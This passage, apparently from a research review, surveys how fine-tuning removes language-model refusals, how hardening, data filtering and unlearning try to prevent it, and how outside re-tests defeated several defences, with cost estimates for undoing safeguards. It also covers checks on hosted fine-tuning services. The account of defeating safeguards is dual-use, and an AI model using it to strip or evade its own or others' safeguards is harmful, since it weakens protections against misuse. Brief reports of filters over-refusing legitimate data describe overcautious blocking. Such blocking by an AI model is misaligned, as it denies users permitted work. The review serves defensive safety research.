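The trend may be steeper than these figures show. Each WMDP question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right. Correcting for guessing turns 55% into (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.40 and 85% into 0.80. The largest model's score is then about twice the smallest model's, instead of about one and a half times.

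In other respects, the measure may overstate how much the models could help with harmful requests. Multiplying the two averages assumes that a model is as accurate on the requests it accepts as on the harmless test questions, and real requests for help with a weapon are probably harder. Fine-tuning also made the models' answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, a loss that did not show up in multiple-choice accuracy. The loss was smaller in the larger models, which also had more knowledge to offer. The trend may not hold for other models, because the evidence comes from only two model families, neither of them hardened.

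These results fit with TamperBench's. Removing refusals makes small and large models about equally likely to comply with harmful requests. Small models are cheaper to alter and run, but they give someone misusing them less information than larger models do.

It is less clear how the cost of removing refusals grows with model size. The cost depends on the price of each training step, which rises with the number of weights, and on the number of steps needed. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* points out that nobody had rigorously studied how the number of steps changes with model size for different safeguards. For ordinary refusals, Ji and colleagues and Cao and colleagues found opposite effects of size.

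### How developers harden a model

Hardening means training a model before release so that its safeguards survive later changes to the weights. Most methods are designed to stop an attacker from making the model harmful. Others are designed so that an attack that succeeds also ruins the model's general abilities.

Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, rehearses the attack. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start with a model that already has a safeguard, either refusal training or a method that suppresses dangerous knowledge. They make a copy, fine-tune it as an attacker would and measure how much of the safeguard is left. Then they adjust the original so that the same attack would do less damage, and repeat the process hundreds of times. The training makes this sum as small as possible:

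λ₁ × L_tamper(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. L_tamper is a penalty for the safeguard's failure in the attacked copy, and L_retain is a penalty for lost ability in the original. The two λs set the balance between these penalties. Working out exactly how each original weight affects the attacked copy would take a great deal of computation, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights.

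The choice of penalty mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for making the attacker's training error large, the error rose sharply during the first few steps and then came back down. For dangerous knowledge, training the attacked copy to be as uncertain as possible about its next token worked better, and kept the simulated attacker from making progress throughout all 64 steps.

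Circuit breakers change a model's representations, the patterns of activity inside it as it processes text. One version, representation rerouting, trains the model to make its representations of harmful material orthogonal (at right angles) to the original ones. A prompt that gets past the refusal should then no longer produce a coherent harmful answer. A related method, representation noising (RepNoise), pushes these representations towards random noise. Both methods are meant to remove the internal patterns that a harmful answer would depend on, without changing the rest of the model.

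Self-degrading, or self-destructing, models are designed to lose ability when somebody tampers with them. *A Few Steps Further* describes three designs. SDD trains a model to answer harmful requests with fluent but unrelated text, in the hope that undoing this habit will also damage its ability to follow instructions. CTRAP simulates one step of harmful training and teaches the resulting model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error message. SEAM adjusts the weights so that learning to give harmful answers reduces the model's general ability.

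SEAM's principle can be put in one line. Let *g* be the gradient of the error on harmful answers, meaning the direction in which that error rises fastest, and let *c* be the gradient of the error on ordinary tasks. An attacker takes a small step of size η against *g*, which changes the ordinary error by approximately

−η (g · c)

If the two gradients point in opposite directions, g · c is negative and the ordinary error goes up, so the attacker's model becomes more harmful but worse at ordinary tasks. This holds for a small step from the released weights, but the gradients may not stay opposed as training continues.

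### What the developers of hardened models reported

TAR's first results looked very strong. Before TAR was applied, Llama-3-8B answered 70.5% of WMDP's biosecurity questions correctly. TAR reduced that to 28.1%, close to guessing. After 26 different fine-tuning attacks, the average was only 35.2%, compared with between 61% and 66% for four other methods of suppressing the knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues wrote in this version of the paper that the safeguard withstood hundreds of training steps, and in a later version they raised the claim to 5,000.

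TAR lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the three kinds of dangerous knowledge tested. It was also much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, 63.9% of jailbreaks worked on the TAR model, compared with 72.5% on the ordinary Llama model.

In the same comparison, a model with circuit breakers resisted jailbreaks well until it was fine-tuned, after which they worked 84.8% of the time. The fine-tuned model was nearly as good at conversation as the original. Circuit breakers thus seem to protect a model against jailbreak prompts without making its weights any harder to alter. By contrast, RepNoise's developers reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

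### Re-tests of hardened models

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the tests of RepNoise and TAR on the developers' published models. For RepNoise, they kept the original code, data and settings and changed only the order of the training examples, which they randomized. They ran each attack five times. In two of the three settings, the most successful run made the hardened model almost as harmful as an unprotected one.

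TAR's results depended just as much on chance. Its developers had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and that a third recovered only part of the suppressed biology knowledge, reaching about 45% accuracy. Qi and colleagues ran each of the three attacks five times, and each attack's best run passed 60%. The published numbers were within the range of their results, so the original tests were accurate but reflected attempts that happened to go badly for the attacker, who in practice can try again.

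Small changes to the attack made it even more reliable. Qi and colleagues traced much of TAR's resistance to instability in the first few steps of fine-tuning, which could ruin a run before the model learned anything. The knowledge was still in the model. With its weights unchanged, an early version of the TAR model scored around 25% on the biology questions in its developers' format but more than 45% when the researchers worded the prompt slightly differently and read its full answers.

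Training on material unrelated to the suppressed subject also restored much of the lost ability in both models. For RepNoise, 100 harmless examples were enough. A model cannot learn to answer harmful questions from data that doesn't cover them, so the ability must have survived the hardening. A newer TAR model no longer showed the suppressed ability when the prompt format changed, but it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

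The developers' summary of their tests also made TAR look better. The later version of their paper gave an average over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on one approach. An average is a reasonable guide to what happens to careless users but a poor one to what a determined attacker can do, since the attacker needs only one method that works. Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves reported that LoRA largely defeated the safeguard.

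Casper and colleagues find the same discrepancy across the field. Developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when outside researchers tested them. Hossain and colleagues restate the developers' figure as thousands of steps, which is not equivalent because each step usually uses several examples. At 32 examples a step, 300 steps would cover 9,600 examples. Some of the gap may therefore be a difference in units, but TAR's claim was for 5,000 steps, and it did not hold up when re-tested.

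In a broader test, TamperBench found that three of five published hardened models did no better than the unprotected Llama-3-8B, and the other two showed only partial gains. One of those two, CRL, which extends the circuit-breaker idea, lowered the average harmfulness score after harmless training from 0.35 to 0.26, but the average after malicious training stayed at 0.85. TAR reduced the worst-case score by 0.12. However, even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the unprotected model. Eight points of that drop came from failing to give answers in the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

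Hossain and colleagues then hardened three models themselves, applying seven methods to each. None of the resulting models withstood the full set of attacks while remaining useful. Four of the methods, including SDD, left the average malicious score within 0.04 of the unprotected level on two of the models. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 10% and still failed to keep average harmfulness under 0.70. The researchers used the settings recommended in the original papers, so better-tuned versions might do somewhat better. However, two of the methods still failed against a full-strength attack after tuning.

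The simplest way to attack a hardened model is to keep training it. *A Few Steps Further* tested six defences on each of four models, attacking every combination with 3,375 steps of training at each of three settings. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale. For Llama-3.1-8B at the most aggressive setting, the six hardened models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the unprotected model.

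One combination of method and model resisted the fine-tuning. VAA kept the harmfulness of Zephyr-7B below 0.07 throughout, although the protected model started with much lower general ability than the unprotected version (0.425 against 0.664). On Qwen3-8B, VAA let harmfulness rise to 0.241 by the end of the most aggressive run, but general ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255, which left the attacker with a model of little use. This was a fortunate side effect, since VAA was not designed to make a model lose its general ability under attack. CTRAP, which was designed for that, did worse on Zephyr-7B, where harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while the model lost only about an eighth of its general ability.

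The results suggest that the failures have a common cause. Each of the 15 defences surveyed in *A Few Steps Further* assumes a limited attacker, such as one who takes a certain number of steps or moves the weights a certain distance. The developer has to fix that limit before release, and the attacker can exceed it afterwards. The experiment was limited in that the researchers ran each combination only once, used one collection of harmful examples and did not test methods that try to erase harmful representations. But a defence that fails against a single basic attack is unlikely to withstand a varied one. *TamperTest*, another framework from 2026, measures safety throughout the tampering instead of only before and after.

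Developers have responded by rehearsing longer attacks. TAR has to simulate a new attack for each adjustment to the model, which quickly becomes too expensive. PATCHER, the method in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, simulates an attack of several hundred steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then reuses that change for up to 1,000 steps of safety training, with the goal of making this quantity small:

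α × L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L(θ)

L is the error on safe answers, and reducing it trains the model to answer safely both as released and with the attacker's changes added. α is the weight given to the attacked version, and the researchers set it to one half.

In its developers' tests on a model with 1.5 billion weights, PATCHER did much better than ordinary safety training when the attacker's data resembled the simulated attacks. With PATCHER, 18% to 27% of harmful requests got harmful answers, compared with 39% to 59% with ordinary safety training. The advantage shrank with unfamiliar data, in one case to 71% against 76%, and also as the attacker used more data. Training took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times with the attack and defence running in parallel on separate chips. The results are encouraging given the modest extra training time, but TAR and RepNoise also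 looked strong in their own developers' tests.

Work from 2026, including *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, found that hardened models are also vulnerable to changes that need no training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that tests of tamper resistance should cover these changes.

### Does raising the cost still help?

Defenders can reply that an imperfect safeguard is still useful if it makes misuse slower or more expensive. TAR's developers never claimed to stop an attacker who could afford to train a comparable model from scratch. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and say the practical aim is to make this sufficiently burdensome. Even Qi and colleagues allow that the defences they broke may make attacks more expensive for some attackers. They compare a good safety claim to the rating on a household safe,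 which is useful because it specifies the burglar's tools and how long the safe can withstand them. A rating may certify, for example, that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

The evidence for hardening models against fine-tuning is strongest when the tampering is weak or accidental. When Hossain and colleagues tested a short attack with very little harmful data, a tuned version of one defence, Booster, cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. The same defence did almost nothing against a full-strength attack. Hardening could therefore help honest users who would otherwise remove the refusals by accident, or a provider that limits how customers can train its models.

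Safeguards have so far added very little to the cost of an attack by someone who holds the weights and means harm. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments cost about $200, or 2 cents a step. A safeguard that lasts 300 steps therefore adds $6 to the cost of an attack, and one that lasted 5,000 would add $100. Larger models cost more per step, but a defence would have to withstand far more training than any has in outside tests before the cost became a serious obstacle. Many attackers can also avoid this cost by downloading a copy that somebody else has altered.

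An attacker needs training data as well as money, and Casper and colleagues leave open whether obtaining that data could be a real bottleneck. It is hardly one for removing refusals, since *The Safety Gap Toolkit* used only 51 harmful examples. It could become one if the model lacked the dangerous knowledge and the attacker had to supply it.

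## Experiments with models that never learned dangerous material

Besides training a model to refuse, developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of it by filtering the training data. They can also try to remove the knowledge before release, which researchers call unlearning.

### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* is the main test of filtering training data as a defence against fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary web text and some on the same text with documents related to biological weapons removed. Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens in the main stage and another 50 billion in a final stage with more instructional and specialist text.

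To build the filter, the researchers had a language model pick out 6,178 technical terms from about 15,000 papers on sensitive biology. A program then searched every training document for those terms. More than 90% of documents contained too few of them to need checking and stayed in the data. A classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents then flagged which of the rest to remove. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, which was 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in the final stage.

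Filtering with the classifier throughout took 0.83% as much computing as training one model. The table shows the models' scores on two forms of WMDP's biology questions. In the multiple-choice form, the model sees all four options, while in the other it rates each answer separately and can't compare them. Guessing would score about 25% on both. General ability is the average score on four standard tests.

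| Filter | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, answers rated separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Terms only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Terms only, with the classifier added in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Terms and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

When answers were rated separately, filtering lowered scores to about the level of guessing. In the multiple-choice form, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above guessing and the filtered models still scored 9 to 10 points above it. Filtering hardly changed general ability. But even the unfiltered model knew little biology, because O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it could answer half of the standard WMDP questions, so the results are weaker evidence about models that know far more.

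The researchers then trained the models on 24,453 papers from the sensitive part of the WMDP collection. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, or about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best post-training safeguards they tested could resist. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly undid circuit breakers. Adding false biology to the training data worked no better than filtering alone.

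In a University of Oxford announcement (2025), co-author Stephen Casper said the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This claim is too strong. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. They estimate that one full training run takes about 10 hours on a single H200 chip, or $50 at $5 an hour. The forum estimate of $200 is closer to the cost of all four original runs, $170 at the same rate.

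An attacker may find it harder to get the text than to pay for the computing. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Nobody knows how good the training data has to be, but O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to assemble a good set. Their estimate is rough because the $200,000 also covered the test questions and the papers were already published.

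The main limit of filtering is that a model can still use information it reads in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used Claude to help write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of sensitive biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breakers prevented this only until someone fine-tuned the model. None of the defences the team tested, alone or combined, withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and text supplied in the prompt.

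### Unlearning

Unlearning starts from a model that already has the knowledge. One widely tested method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains the model so that dangerous text pushes its activations in a random direction, while other text produces much the same activations as before.

Models that have undergone unlearning do badly on dangerous questions, but often only until the next round of training. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which fine-tuning on just 10 unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities of a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method, so the knowledge must still have been there. Rosati and colleagues tested several well-known unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B, then trained the model on about 1,000 WMDP biology questions. None of the methods stopped it from relearning the subject, as measured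 on 255 other questions.

*Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the return of unlearned knowledge to "spurious suppressors". On this account, unlearning teaches the model to block the knowledge from its answers without erasing it, and retraining removes the block.

An experiment by Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, supports this explanation. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model until its outputs in both languages almost exactly matched those of the English-only model, so it appeared to have unlearned Korean. But when they trained it on Korean again, it relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly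 as the English-only model.

So a model can behave as if it had never learned something and still retain most of it in its weights. A developer could therefore unlearn first and then distil the result into a new model, which would copy the behaviour without the hidden knowledge. Lee and colleagues tried this with three unlearning methods, including RMU. The distilled models relearned the removed material much more slowly than models that had only been through unlearning, and in some cases nearly as slowly as models trained on filtered data.

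Training a fresh model is expensive, so they also tested a cheaper version called UNDO, which partly damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ_start = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN

where N is random noise, β sets its scale and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model it replaces. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as hard to reverse as perfect filtering, with 60% to 80% of the computing and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. Those figures come from small models that had to forget a language or some arithmetic. Lee and colleagues report that the method also made unlearning more durable on WMDP.

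Other new methods change the unlearned model directly. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tests one called BECON on a model with 7 billion weights. After retraining on 60 examples, the model scored 63% on WMDP biology with an older unlearning method alone and only 36% with BECON added. But retraining on so few examples is a very weak attack, and several hardened models that passed much longer tests by their own developers failed when outsiders tested them.

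### Larger and finer tests

Later experiments mostly use stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, because small research models know too little about weapons for researchers to measure a loss. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep medical knowledge out of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights while preserving their knowledge of biology. They compared removing individual medical tokens from the training text with the usual method of removing whole documents. On medical text, their largest token-filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing, compared with about one-thirtieth for document filtering. Both methods had more effect on larger models, and token filtering removed less knowledge of biology for the same loss of medical knowledge.

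Researchers have also combined filtering with other changes to pretraining. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, applied their method, selective gradient masking, to biology articles in Wikipedia. It confines what the model learns from those articles to a small set of weights, which the developer sets to zero after training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical documents but, every 50 training steps, used some of them for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text.

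Both teams measured how many tokens of fine-tuning it took to bring a model back to the level of an unfiltered one.

| Experiment | Method | Tokens to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues, biology, 254 million weights | RMU | 13 million |
| | Filtering biology articles | 85 million |
| | Filtering related subjects too | 92 million |
| | Selective gradient masking | 92 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi, medicine, 1.03 billion weights | Filtering documents | 0.10 million |
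| | Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| | Filtering tokens | 0.23 million |
| | Filtering documents, with DETER's reverse steps | 2.09 million |

The two experiments gave vastly different estimates of how durable filtering is, probably in part because of when they stopped fine-tuning. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned on medical journal articles until the model predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model without this fine-tuning. A model can reach that point partly by learning the articles' style, without learning all the medicine. On tests of medical knowledge, the DETER model was still behind the filtered one at the end of fine-tuning. Within their experiment, DETER multiplied the fine-tuning needed to match the unfiltered model by 20, though by only 3 in their smallest model. But even the improved safeguard took only 2.09 million tokens to undo, about 0.01% of the amount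 used in the model's pretraining.

Maiwald and colleagues found much the same with protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on data without viral proteins, which made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions for others. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. This cost $47 to $79 for the largest model and, at the same prices, less than 14 cents for the two smallest. Most of the relevant sequences are public, so obtaining the data isn't much of an obstacle in this field.

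### Filtering in released models

Several developers say they filtered the training data of models they have released. Maiwald and colleagues mention two biology models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open. Evo 2's training data leaves out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open's leaves out a large set of viral proteins. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) pointed out that nobody had fully tested such filtering against fine-tuning.

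Rathi and Radford write that most leading developers of general language models do some basic filtering of their training data, citing OpenAI, Google and Meta. But when O'Brien and colleagues reviewed developers' public statements in 2025, they found none that explained precisely what the company had removed, how much it had removed, or how it had checked the result. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found the filtering in OpenAI's gpt-oss ineffective. A developer's claim that it filtered its data is therefore not much evidence that a model's safeguards will last, unless the finished model has been tested.

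### Which dangers filtering can address

Filtering seems to work best on specialised knowledge that comes from a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues contrast such knowledge with tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which don't depend on any particular fact. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones, and have not been consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour.

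Hacking is a difficult case because finding a flaw to fix it takes much of the same skill as finding it to attack. Casper and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering can separate the two. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, isolated what a model learned from cybersecurity papers. But they judged success mainly by how well the model predicted such papers. A model that predicts them badly may still be able to attack software if it writes good code, and a developer couldn't remove code from the training data without ruining the product.

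Even where filtering works, it can remove useful science. In one test of the *Deep Ignorance* term list, only 44% of the documents it flagged were about the sensitive subjects. The list included "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", which are common in ordinary medical research. Adding a classifier or filtering single tokens reduces this loss, but some knowledge is both dangerous and useful.

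GRAM, a method developed by Roland and colleagues, adds a small module to the model for each sensitive subject and directs much of what the model learns about that subject into the module. A developer can switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. One training run produced five versions of a model at a fifth of the cost of training five filtered models. In models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, switching off a module worked about as well as filtering the training data. But the researchers tested retraining with only about half a million tokens, and they expect a larger attack to recover some of the ability. A company that publishes its weights would have to leave the modules out, so the method helps trusted researchers only if they can get a separate version that includes them.

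Filters also miss some documents. When Shilov and colleagues deliberately let some of the unwanted text through, even a small amount removed much of filtering's effect. Selective gradient masking lost less of its effect, because mislabelled text still mostly changed the weights set aside for removal. In the Wikipedia experiment, masking slowed general learning by about 6%.

The method of filtering also affects whether a model that never learned dangerous material can recognise a dangerous request well enough to refuse it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary ones. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

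A model that never learned dangerous material might still find it by searching. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the person using the model could look up the same information, so the model adds little. This is right for a single fact on a single page, but less convincing when the task is to find twenty papers, notice which ones contradict each other and apply them to a failed experiment. Still, a model that never learned the subject may be bad at that task. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own subject better than novices do, but that, to their knowledge, nobody had directly tested whether the same holds for large models.

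### Why filtering may suit small, cheap models

Small models hold fewer facts to begin with, as the WMDP scores in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* showed. They may also be worse at reasoning from a paper in the prompt, though this is a guess. If they are, supplied text would do less to make up for what the filter removed. *Deep Ignorance* tested supplied text at only one model size, and its models, small by current standards, used the abstracts well. But the questions were meant to be trivial for anyone who had the abstract, so a small model could answer them and still fail at tasks that require several steps.

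Cost is a better reason. Unlike an output classifier, filtering adds nothing to the cost of an answer. It does take up a larger share of a small model's training budget, because the filter has to read the same amount of text whatever the size of the model. By the formula O'Brien and colleagues use, training a model with 1 billion weights on their data would take

8.32 × 10⁹ × (5.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 4.6 × 10²¹ operations

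and their filter used 2.6 × 10²⁰, or about 6% of that. A developer that trains several tiers on the same text pays for the filter only once.

Many small models are also made by distillation, which gives developers a convenient point to apply unlearning. Lee and colleagues suggest removing the dangerous knowledge from a copy of the teacher and then training the student on that copy's outputs. If developers filtered only the student's ordinary training text and used an unfiltered teacher, the student might learn some of the missing material from the teacher's answers.

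Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues, however, all found that filtering took more capability away from larger models. Maiwald and colleagues also found that larger models cost more to retrain. Someone who has a small filtered model's weights and the right text can therefore easily restore what filtering removed, though they will still have only a small model. For cheap models, filtering is most useful against people who never retrain them and customers who fine-tune them for other purposes.

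## Records and tests of hosted fine-tuning services

A hosted fine-tuning service keeps the fine-tuned model on the provider's machines, so the provider can check the customer, the training data and the finished model, and then monitor how the model is used. Services differ in which checks they run, and they publish very little about how well the checks work.

### OpenAI's withdrawal

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in three steps. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it shut out organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers cannot create new jobs from 6 January 2027.

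Existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models, which will be soon for most of them. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini all shut down on 14 January 2027, eight days after training ends. OpenAI had scheduled GPT-4.1 nano to shut down on 23 October 2026. Some customers may be able to keep a model longer by buying dedicated capacity. For everyone else, OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, which customers cannot fine-tune.

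OpenAI explained the decision in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). It said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than older ones, and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". As a result, it said, it was seeing fewer uses that needed fine-tuning. None of these reasons concerns safety, and there is no public evidence that safety played a part.

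OpenAI's prices support the part about cost. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, its price list, gives these rates per million tokens for fine-tuned models at the standard speed:

| Model | Training | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | $25 | $3 | $12 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned | $5 | $0.80 | $3.20 |

Training is cheap. Three passes over 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each come to 1.5 million tokens, which cost $7.50 on GPT-4.1 mini and $37.50 on GPT-4.1. The costs add up when a customer uses the fine-tuned model. Input to fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini costs eight times as much per token as input to Luna, so for the same money a customer could send Luna a prompt eight times as long, filled with instructions and worked examples.

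Other providers evidently still see demand for fine-tuning. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, by a Microsoft employee posting as davevoutila (2026), reported that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of those two models. Sawers reports an explanation that fits both facts from Laurie Voss of Arize, a company that makes monitoring tools for AI. Voss thinks a few companies with specialist teams are training models more than ever, while everyone else now improves the prompts and tools around a model without changing the model itself.

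### What customers can still fine-tune

Google is expanding its fine-tuning service while OpenAI winds its own down. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* record that supervised fine-tuning became generally available for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash on 19 October 2026, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November. Fine-tuning some of these models used to require Google's approval. In *Allowlist request*, a customer posting as Dev_Team1 asked for permission to fine-tune 3.1 Flash-Lite for a live interview product because the menu showed only the older 2.5 models. The release notes announce no fine-tuning for any Gemini 4 model.

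Google Cloud says it bills training by the number of tokens in the dataset times the number of passes through it. Fine-tuned Gemini 3 models use up prepaid capacity faster than the originals. Customers can train models with example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, or reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, Google Cloud suggests that a few dozen to a few hundred prompts are often enough, and it lets customers combine up to 16 scoring functions.

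Microsoft offers the widest mix of models for fine-tuning. In May 2026, its *Customize a model with fine-tuning* listed the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, the small reasoning model o4-mini, and four open-weight models, from Ministral-3B up to Llama-3.3-70B. It also listed GPT-5, for reinforcement fine-tuning only. Later that month, Microsoft moved GPT-5 fine-tuning from a private trial to a regular service that still requires approval. Customers pay by the hour to keep a fine-tuned OpenAI model available on Microsoft's cloud, even when no one uses it.

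Anthropic does not appear to run its own public fine-tuning service. Sawers reported in May 2026 that companies could still fine-tune Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models. When Amazon made this option generally available in 2024, it covered Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model.

Hosted fine-tuning of closed models is mostly limited to cheaper or older models. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025. All the Gemini 3 models on Google's list belong to its cheaper Flash and Flash-Lite lines. The exceptions are GPT-5, which was OpenAI's flagship in August 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the top tier of its generation, which Google still let customers fine-tune in late 2025. None of these services lists GPT-6 or Gemini 4 for fine-tuning. OpenAI sells specialised versions of GPT-6 for law, cybersecurity and the life sciences, but it makes them itself and limits the last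 two to vetted customers.

This limits what an attacker could gain from a hosted service. An attacker who removes GPT-4.1's refusals gets the knowledge in a model from early 2025, and many open-weight models now contain at least as much. Gemini 3.8 Flash is a more serious case because it is clearly good with code and any Google Cloud customer can now fine-tune it. Google uses it as the default model in CodeMender, its tool for finding and fixing security flaws.

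### Checking the customer and the data

A provider can first check who the customer is. OpenAI required organisations to verify their identity before reinforcement fine-tuning, and Google and Microsoft have used approval lists for new models. Microsoft's standard roles also let ordinary users at the customer's company train a model, but only an owner can deploy one.

Identity checks deter people who want to stay anonymous and make it harder for someone whose account was closed to come back. They don't detect a verified customer who means harm or a stolen account. They also don't prevent a law firm from weakening its model's refusals by accident, because the firm has given its real identity.

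The next check is on the training data. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* guide for GPT-4o and GPT-4 describes an automatic scan for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the scan finds material above a set severity, the job fails before training starts. Microsoft tells the customer which categories caused the failure and does not charge for the job.

Screening data before training costs little and stops the crudest misuse, such as uploading a file of openly harmful answers. It cannot find a problem that isn't in the data. Harmless datasets such as Alpaca would pass the scan but can still weaken refusals. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, including Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) in *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, have also shown that screening alone is not enough to stop deliberate misuse.

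Screening can also reject good data. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complained that OpenAI had refused a clean training file as unsafe without explaining what triggered the block. Another objected to investing time and money in a dataset only to have it blocked a month later. These customers may be wrong about their own data, and their complaints don't show how often good data is rejected. But such rejections are a real problem for a hospital or a security company, whose legitimate data is full of injuries or attacks.

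### Testing the finished model

The most promising check for accidental damage is for the provider to send the new model harmful requests after training and see how it responds. This can reveal weakened refusals whatever the cause.

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes how OpenAI tests every fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, violence, self-harm, illegal acts and sexual content involving minors. Each category has its own pass mark, and OpenAI blocks the model from use if too many of its answers fail in any category. The customer learns which categories the model failed and can add training examples to fix the problem. Microsoft also tests the finished model, by simulating conversations with it in the same four categories as its data scan. Customers can't change the pass marks, and the service records only whether the model passed or failed.

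Neither company publishes its pass marks, the number of test questions or the error rates. That makes it hard to know how much a pass is worth, and a little arithmetic shows why the missing numbers matter. Suppose a sound model has a 1% chance of failing each of OpenAI's 13 categories by bad luck, and that the categories are independent. Its chance of failing at least one is

1 − 0.99¹³ ≈ 0.12

so about one honest customer in eight would get a rejection. A provider that wants to avoid this has to set looser pass marks, and will then let through more models that really have deteriorated. The number of questions matters as well. If a model gives unsafe answers 5% of the time and the test asks 100 questions in a category, the measured rate will typically be off by about 2 percentage points, since √(0.05 × 0.95 / 100) ≈ 0.022. A model close to the pass mark could go either way.

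In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports that a GPT-4.1 mini model failed OpenAI's safety test after training on a dataset that had passed before with the same settings. The data taught the model to plan data analysis. A reply in the thread said that OpenAI had released an update to stop this happening, which suggests a fault in the test rather than chance. Automatic judges can also misread odd but harmless answers, as Llama Guard did with single-letter replies.

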